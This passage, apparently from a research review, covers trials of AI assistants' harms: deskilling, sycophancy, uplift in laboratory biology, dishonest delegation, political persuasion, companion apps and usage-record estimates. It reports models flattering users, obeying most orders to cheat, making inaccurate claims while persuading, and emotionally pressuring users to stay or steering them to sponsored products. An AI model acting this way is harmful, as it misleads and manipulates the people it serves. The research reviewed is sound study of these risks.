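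Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. On coding they came close to the firm's own data scientists, who worked without AI. Afterwards, both groups of consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT and did about equally well. This finding is weaker than the one from Turkey, since the consultants who had used ChatGPT showed no gain in knowledge but didn't fall behind the others. Five questions are also too few to detect small differences. Still, a manager who judged the ChatGPT users by their output would have greatly overestimated what they could do alone.

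The consultants who had used ChatGPT also judged its abilities less accurately. They rated it five to ten percentage points more likely to solve each of four problems that it could not solve. Experience with ChatGPT seems to have increased the optimism behind automation bias.

These trials concern people acquiring a skill. The most relevant evidence that experts lose one comes from a study of a different kind of AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the video during a bowel examination. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,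 in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A fall of six percentage points among experienced doctors is worrying, and the measure matters more to patients than a quiz score. But every centre adopted the software, so the study had no control group. The later patients may have been healthier in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or the doctors may have been busier. The software also differs from generative assistants. It highlights spots on a screen, whereas an assistant can write a whole report or explain its reasoning, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about the effect of assistants. The study does make it more plausible that professionals can lose a skill within months of getting help with it.

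### Emotional dependence and flattery

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

The random assignment had modest and mixed effects. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. At first, people using voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but that advantage shrank among heavy users.

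The most alarming result was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so heavy use may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to use it heavily, or both. The shrinking advantage of voice is also hard to interpret, because it depends partly on how much people chose to talk. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether using it is worse than not using it. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for instance by giving some people a daily limit.

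Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Their 2025 preprint reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, they compared people who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict with people who received less flattering ones. Some participants discussed a real conflict of their own.

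Those who received flattery became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and said they would be more willing to use it again. Because assignment was random, the flattery probably caused these differences. But participants reported only their intentions, and many may have apologised the next day anyway. Wanting to use a model again is also much weaker than the dependence of someone who has stopped seeing friends, or of the people in lawsuits over chatbots. Cheng and colleagues showed one part of the cycle, that people are drawn back to an assistant that flatters them, but testing the rest would take a longer trial.

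### Small samples and short periods

A trial needs far more people to detect a small effect than a large one. A common rule is that each group needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. That is about 30 people per group for an effect of 0.74, close to the 26 that Shen and Tamkin had, and 400 for an effect of 0.2. With 18 people per group, as in the essay experiment, an effect would have to be about 0.94 to have the same chance of being detected.

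Significant results from small trials tend to exaggerate the effect. If the true effect size is 0.2, a trial with 26 people per group will usually miss it, and will reach significance mostly when chance makes the gap look much larger. Shen and Tamkin registered their analysis in advance, which limits picking of favourable results, but their estimate of 0.74 may well be too high. The larger trials in Turkey and by Liu and colleagues suggest an effect nearer 0.2 for brief use, though their tasks were different.

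Researchers may also underestimate the harm if the comparison group secretly uses AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched to a platform with screen recordings for the main trial. Secret AI use would be much harder to prevent in trials that run for months at home or in an office.

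The timing of the tests is a more serious problem than the sample size. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after removing the assistant, so they cannot say whether the effect lasts until the next day. They cite a 2025 randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT for coursework had lasting losses in performance. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use, but such comparisons between studies can easily miss a real difference.

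*PAUSE* (2026) describes the largest recent evidence, an analysis of 3.2 million student interactions over ten years with an adaptive tutor, a program that adjusts problems to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. The analysis appears to be the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which FutureEd says does not settle how much AI harms learning. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, and the ten years include the pandemic, which disrupted schooling in other ways. Still, the analysis is useful because it finds a pattern similar to that in the experiments, but in ordinary schoolwork, where researchers did not choose the tool or take it away.

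### Whether unaided skill still matters

A more basic objection is that these tests measure the wrong thing. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, a man with Alzheimer's disease always carries a notebook of everything he needs to remember, and they argue that it does for him what memory does for other people. If they are right, testing a person without a reliable assistant is like testing the man without his notebook, and a lower score does not show that the person has become less capable in daily life.

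The Turkish results show how much this objection could matter. A student with GPT Base gains 13.7 marks when the program is available and loses 5.4 when it isn't. If the program is available for a share *p* of future problems, the average change is 13.7*p* − 5.4(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 28%. An adult who nearly always has a phone would seem to gain much more than they lose, provided these effects stay the same over time.

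This calculation treats every mark as equally important, although the moments without an assistant may matter most, as in an emergency or a service outage. It also assumes that people need the skill only when the assistant is missing, but they often need it to judge whether the assistant is right. Clark and Chalmers required that the man trust his notebook automatically, which is reasonable because he wrote it himself, but trusting an assistant automatically is automation bias.

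The objection is therefore strongest for skills that people can safely do without, such as long division for someone with a reliable calculator. It is weak for the programmers, whose job includes catching the assistant's mistakes. It is weaker still for children, because later skills build on earlier ones. A pupil who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra and will hardly know what to ask an assistant about it.

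### How design and habits change the result

The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is the best evidence that harm from offloading is avoidable, since random assignment decided which one students used. Both ran on the same underlying model, but GPT Base lowered exam scores while GPT Tutor had almost no effect on them, good or bad. However, teachers had to prepare GPT Tutor for each problem, and it is unclear whether students would choose it at home, where they could easily use a program that simply gives answers.

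Other experiments suggest that people can learn from AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics* reports a trial with 274 people, in which those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme for disadvantaged students that barred the AI from giving answers, and concludes that this design can help students manage their own learning.

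How people use an assistant also seems to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and identified six patterns of use. The four people who just had the assistant write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and were faster than everyone except those four. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. In the second fractions trial by Liu and colleagues, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints.

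These comparisons are less reliable than the one between the two tutors, because people chose their own habits. The programmers who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious to begin with and might have done well with any tool. The groups of programmers were also tiny. Liu and colleagues found similar starting scores among their groups, but the starting test had only three easy questions. A trial that randomly assigned people to ask for hints or for answers would settle this fairly cheaply.

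Reducing sycophancy may be harder. Students may accept a tutor that withholds answers if their school requires it, but participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the flattering model. A provider that makes its assistant more candid risks losing users to a competitor, so it has less reason to reduce sycophancy than to reduce false answers, which users dislike.

### Firms and public agencies

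Businesses have some direct evidence about their employees' use of assistants, but little about overuse by a whole organisation. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, AI improved work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. Firms therefore need staff who can tell when a task is beyond the assistant's abilities. But the trials with programmers and consultants lasted hours, and nobody has followed randomly chosen teams long enough to see whether their expertise declines.

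One natural experiment is evidence against a loss of skill. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Kreitmeir and Raschky studied 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code after they lost access, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. If a few months of using ChatGPT had badly damaged beginners' skills, they should have struggled without it. But ChatGPT was new, so they had had little time to become dependent on it, and it was much weaker than today's assistants.

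The evidence for government is almost entirely indirect, because none of these trials involved officials doing public work. There is no obvious reason why a benefits clerk would be immune to the effects found in students and programmers, but the size of the effects could differ a lot because clerks already know their job and repeat it every day. The consequences of a clerk's overreliance fall on claimants, who usually cannot take their case to a different office.

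Research priorities partly explain the gap. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten on threats to thinking and mental health, none of them about deskilling. Organisations' own usage data will not fill the gap because, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, such data record tasks and outputs but not whether people could do the work alone. Fan proposes linking the data, with users' consent, to independent tests of skill, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

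An employer could start with a simpler version. A benefits agency could choose some clerks at random to read one file in five without a summary. After six months, it could have all the clerks decide the same unfamiliar files unaided and compare their decisions. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 800 clerks, too many for a single town council but not for a national agency or a group of councils. Until someone runs such a trial, organisations that depend on human checks have good reason to keep staff practising the skills those checks require. Practice takes some working time, but without it an office may not discover that its staff have lost a skill until it needs that skill.

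## Experiments on using an assistant to deceive, persuade or attack

Researchers can't ask volunteers to defraud pensioners or build a weapon, so experiments on abuse test a harmless part of what such abuse involves. Participants learn laboratory skills, report dice rolls that determine their pay, or argue about politics with strangers. The results indicate how much an assistant adds to people's ability to do harm, and sometimes to their willingness, but not how many people would go on to do harm.

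### Uplift and the choice of comparison

Uplift is how much more people achieve with an assistant than with the other means available to them:

uplift = success rate with an assistant − success rate with the best ordinary alternative

Suppose 30% of would-be fraudsters succeed with an assistant, 25% with a search engine and 5% with no help. The assistant's uplift is 25 percentage points over no help, but only five over a search engine. The second figure is more useful, because a fraudster without an assistant would use a search engine. At least one AI provider includes a comparison with other tools in its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy's danger threshold as "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)".

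Many studies divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. A ratio of two could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so a ratio means little without the rates themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word doesn't specify what a study measured. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with ratios and confidence intervals.

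Uplift results also go out of date quickly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70, so even closely related models can differ considerably. Trials take months to design and run, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns against treating a single trial as a baseline for AI in general, because the systems change so fast. The ordinary alternative to an assistant is changing too, as search engines add AI answers.

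### Beginners in a laboratory

AI companies and governments are particularly worried about uplift in biology, where models do very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner do physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that required skills with both medical and harmful uses, and nobody taught them how. The models ran without safety classifiers,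 the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so they can't explain the result.

| | Internet only | Internet and assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the core tasks | 5 | 4 |
| Completion rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

uplift = 4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

People with assistants did slightly worse, but one more success among them would have made the two groups equal. Because there were so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift is wide, from about −10 to +7 percentage points. Hong and colleagues report the result as a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

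Before the trial's results were known, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the assistant group to succeed. The trial is evidence against that uplift of 15 points, which is well outside its interval. But the forecast also implied that the assistant group's success rate would be 2.25 times the internet group's, and the trial can't exclude that ratio. Assistants might have more than doubled a beginner's chances, but from a lower starting point than the forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

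People with assistants mostly did better on the researchers' other measures. On one of the tasks, 68.8% succeeded with an assistant and 55.3% without, a difference of 13.5 points that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with an assistant than without. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated a success ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, though they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The most likely explanation is that the assistants helped a little, mainly with getting started.

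Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. This is a good reason to report all three scores, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends.

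One possible reason for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, which people gain by working with their hands. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single assistant, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) and found that the assistants had frequently given wrong advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial today could easily find more uplift.

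The null result is therefore evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case. A positive result would not have shown that a beginner could carry out an attack either, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked what it would imply if a repeat of the trial found that assistants multiplied success by five. Forecasters associated that finding with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because laboratory skill is just one of the obstacles.

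### Cheating through a machine

Many people who could cheat don't, because they would feel dishonest. Handing the task to a machine may make cheating feel less like lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a dice game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they earned the most by reporting a six every time. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple computer program to do it.

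| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By giving the program an exact rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could leave the details to the machine. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. The last figure probably overstates the dishonesty, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, and someone might choose a middle setting without much thought. But the pattern was almost the same in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate.

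People instruct ChatGPT in ordinary language rather than by setting a dial, so the researchers also had 390 people write instructions that way. About 25% of these instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, roughly the same share as with exact rules. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked a language model to cheat more than they asked another person. In a similar experiment about tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

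The larger difference was in how often people and language models obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice game. Without an assistant, a dishonest manager would ordinarily have to rely on an employee, who may refuse. On these figures, an assistant would carry out roughly 20 to 70 more of every 100 such orders than an employee would.

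These models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. The most anyone could earn from the dice was 60 cents. It isn't safe to assume that current models refuse more often, because GPT-4 responded better to warnings against cheating than the three newer models did. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited the specific act and came at the end of the user's instructions, but a business can hardly write one for every way its staff might cheat. It may be easier to let people choose to do a task themselves, which 74% of participants said they would prefer in future.

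### Political persuasion and accuracy

Persuading people is usually legitimate. The largest trials measure persuasion in general, so they show how persuasive assistants are but not who would abuse them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the models moved them 9.4 points further towards the assigned position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

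Tailoring messages with personal information added less than half a point to AI's persuasive effect, although many people fear this kind of persuasion. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect much more, from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

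| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in a highly persuasive one. The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered most for persuasion, and models that produced more claims tended to get more of them wrong. A campaigner who wants only to win could therefore spread a lot of false information without asking the model for any.

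### How much better than a human persuader

The 9.4 points don't measure uplift, because the control group heard no argument, whereas a campaign without an assistant would use people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. All argued by text, and many of the people could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

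| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Lead of the AI models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' lead over members of the public was twice their lead over coached debaters, so claims about AI's persuasive power depend heavily on which people the models competed against. The last row compares the debaters only with the models in the same experiment. In that comparison, the models led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching.

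Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The models wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

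In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. A fraudster running a fake charity would want the same skill, although donating to a real one isn't a harm.

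Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The uplift from using a model instead of a human was then 1.5 points. That could still matter in a close vote if the conversations happened shortly beforehand or often. But the participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters are likely to talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long.

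### Companion apps and hidden advertising

A business can also use these skills on its own customers. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, never did this, so the average across all six was 31%.

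To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion they had built and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages. The most effective message hinted that the companion had one more thing to say. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages after an ordinary farewell. They stayed out of curiosity and didn't report enjoying it more.

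An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and nobody has tested whether such replies make people dependent over months. The experiment's implications for competition are more worrying, because customers are unlikely to punish the tactic that works best. In a further test, people who saw clingy or controlling replies were more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but the hint about one more thing caused no significant backlash. Whether the apps' owners are abusing anyone depends on what they intended, which an audit of replies can't reveal, since a model could have picked up clinginess from its training text.

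Assistants that help people shop give businesses a more direct way to profit. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

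| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Placed high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

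A persuasive chatbot beat ordinary search by 38.8 points at selling sponsored books. Nearly all of this gain came from what the chatbot wrote, since a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did little better than search. Labels barely reduced the gain, and the reduction could have been due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but a dishonest shop would still have sold far more sponsored books this way than with search.

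It is less clear how much the shoppers lost. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, these books were no worse on average than the others. People in all the groups kept their book at similar rates when offered a dollar in its place. After Salvi and colleagues revealed the persuasion, the share who kept it fell by about five points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. In a real shop, the sponsored product may well cost more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, after gentle prompting by the operator. It also reports that a short request from the user, such as asking for a table, can nearly eliminate sponsored recommendations. But these tests didn't involve real customers, and customers who don't suspect steering have no reason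 to make such a request.

### What the trials imply about governments

Nobody can test abuse by a government in this way, because a security service would have to let outsiders choose its targets at random and publish the results, and the targets could not consent without learning of the operation. Researchers could measure a related ability, for instance by timing analysts as they search made-up messages for fictional dissidents, but finding out whether any state does this to real people requires investigating actual operations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also notes that uplift to groups and institutions matters, but says that most trials will probably recruit college students.

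The persuasion trials tentatively suggest what a propaganda ministry could gain from similar models. It can already hire professionals, so its gain per conversation would probably be closer to the four to six points over skilled persuaders than to the eight over ordinary people. The larger benefit would be saved labour. Talking to a million people for 14 minutes each takes about 233,000 hours, or roughly 130 full-time staff for a year. A large state could afford that without AI, but reaching 50 million people would take 6,500 staff. Assistants would therefore make the most difference to small states and very large campaigns.

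Keeping the most advanced models from a hostile government might not prevent it from using a chatbot to persuade people. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, which raised its effect from about six points to nine, as high as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The government would still need people to join the conversation and stay in it. The effects might also last longer in a state that controls the news than they did in Britain, where participants went back to hearing other views, but no trial has tested this.

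People already bring their political questions to assistants, so a government that put pressure on a provider might not need to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that the companies that control the leading models can decide which positions those models will argue for.

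## How common heavy and careless use is, from usage records and surveys

Trials can measure the effects of using an assistant in a particular way, but not how common that use is in ordinary life. Providers can estimate this from their conversation records, and researchers can estimate it from surveys. The two methods often produce very different numbers, mostly because they count different things.

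### How providers study millions of conversations

No team could read every conversation a provider holds, and users would object if it tried. Providers therefore use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, and nowadays the classifier is usually a language model with written instructions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude:

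1. They drew a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.
2. A small, cheap model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained.
3. A stronger model rated each remaining conversation on several scales from "none" to "severe".
4. The software grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries of each group, so the researchers could learn what happened without reading anyone's chat.

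To check the ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations. The stronger model's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

Such checks are often small. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post, notes that OpenAI's best-known usage study tested its classifiers on only 149 conversations, and that the human raters often disagreed with each other. For *ShareChat* (2025), a study of five chatbots, two researchers labelled 100 messages by topic, and the classifier matched their agreed labels 82% of the time.

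Usage records are a good way to count requests, but even a perfect classifier of chats couldn't reliably identify the careless ones, because misuse usually depends on whether someone made a check outside the chat. If a man asks ChatGPT whether he can take two medicines together, the record doesn't show whether he then rang a pharmacist, or whether he fell ill. If he also asked Gemini, OpenAI has no record of that.

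### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and outside researchers, is the standard baseline. OpenAI says the sample was 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages, and tutoring or teaching for about 10%.

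None of these topics is harmful in itself. The tutoring label doesn't distinguish between messages from students who want a hint and messages from students who want an answer to copy. In the Turkish school trial, that difference determined whether exam scores fell.

In newer OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations, the share of work messages continued to fall steadily until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people also use ChatGPT more the longer they have it, but this growth is not necessarily overuse. Someone who starts asking for recipes and translations as well as help with letters will send more messages and may be no worse off.

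The newest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 but still covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. OpenAI says in its material on India that leaving out company accounts probably understates business use. The data include some business use because employees also work through personal accounts, but the published figures do not separate company employees from government employees.

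One provider's records are also a poor guide to how people use another's assistant. In *ShareChat*, requests for information made up 34% of messages to ChatGPT but 43% of those to xAI's assistant, Grok. Sorting conversations by a fixed list of topics can hide uses specific to a country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI study, examined conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It sorted them with OpenAI's topics and again with software that had no preset topics, and the uses specific to each country appeared in the second sorting.

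### Turning a small percentage into a number of people

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress or dependence. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), these were the shares in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
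| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure that Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. For emotional attachment, the calculation is:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The same calculation gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Applying the same attachment rate to today's 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million people, but OpenAI has changed its models since then and the rate may well be different now.

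The calculation assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes. A real one misses some affected people and wrongly flags some unaffected ones, and the second kind of error matters enormously when nearly everyone is unaffected. If both error rates are known, the true share is:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of affected people whom the classifier flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaffected people it flags. In its post, OpenAI gives neither rate and doesn't say whether the published percentages already allow for errors, so the table below uses invented rates. In every row, the classifier flags 0.15% of 800 million users.

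| False alarms per 10,000 unaffected users | Affected users detected | Affected users in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.2 million |
| 0 | 80% | 1.5 million |
| 1 | 50% | 2.2 million |
| 5 | 80% | 1.0 million |
| 10 | 80% | 0.5 million |

In the last row, the classifier correctly classifies 99.9% of unaffected people, yet two thirds of the people it flags are unaffected. At 15 false alarms per 10,000, every flag could be false. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. If the error rates fall within the table's range, the attachment figure can fairly be read as around a million, perhaps half or double that.

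A weekly count also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. It could be the same 1.2 million people every week, which would mean lasting dependence, or a different 1.2 million each week, which would mean 62 million people having one bad week each. OpenAI could find out which by following anonymous accounts over time.

The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis anyway, and someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and is directed to a helpline may be better off. Only the attachment figure comes close to measuring overuse, because OpenAI's definition includes attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

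### Conversations in which people may give up their own judgement

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked beyond crises and asked whether a conversation could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next.

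In a severe case of the first kind, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours and the police are jointly stalking them. In a severe case of the third kind, a user might have Claude write every message to their partner, send each one unchanged and come back for the next.

The most common severe form, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In a separate test, the weaker model they used for initial screening wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Correcting for that alone would raise the daily figure to about 86,000. Mistakes by the stronger model could raise or lower it.

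Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks Claude about relationship problems.

The researchers also found signs that the harm had actually happened, in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs and 0.018% for distorted actions. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret sending an AI-written message have little reason to return and tell Claude.

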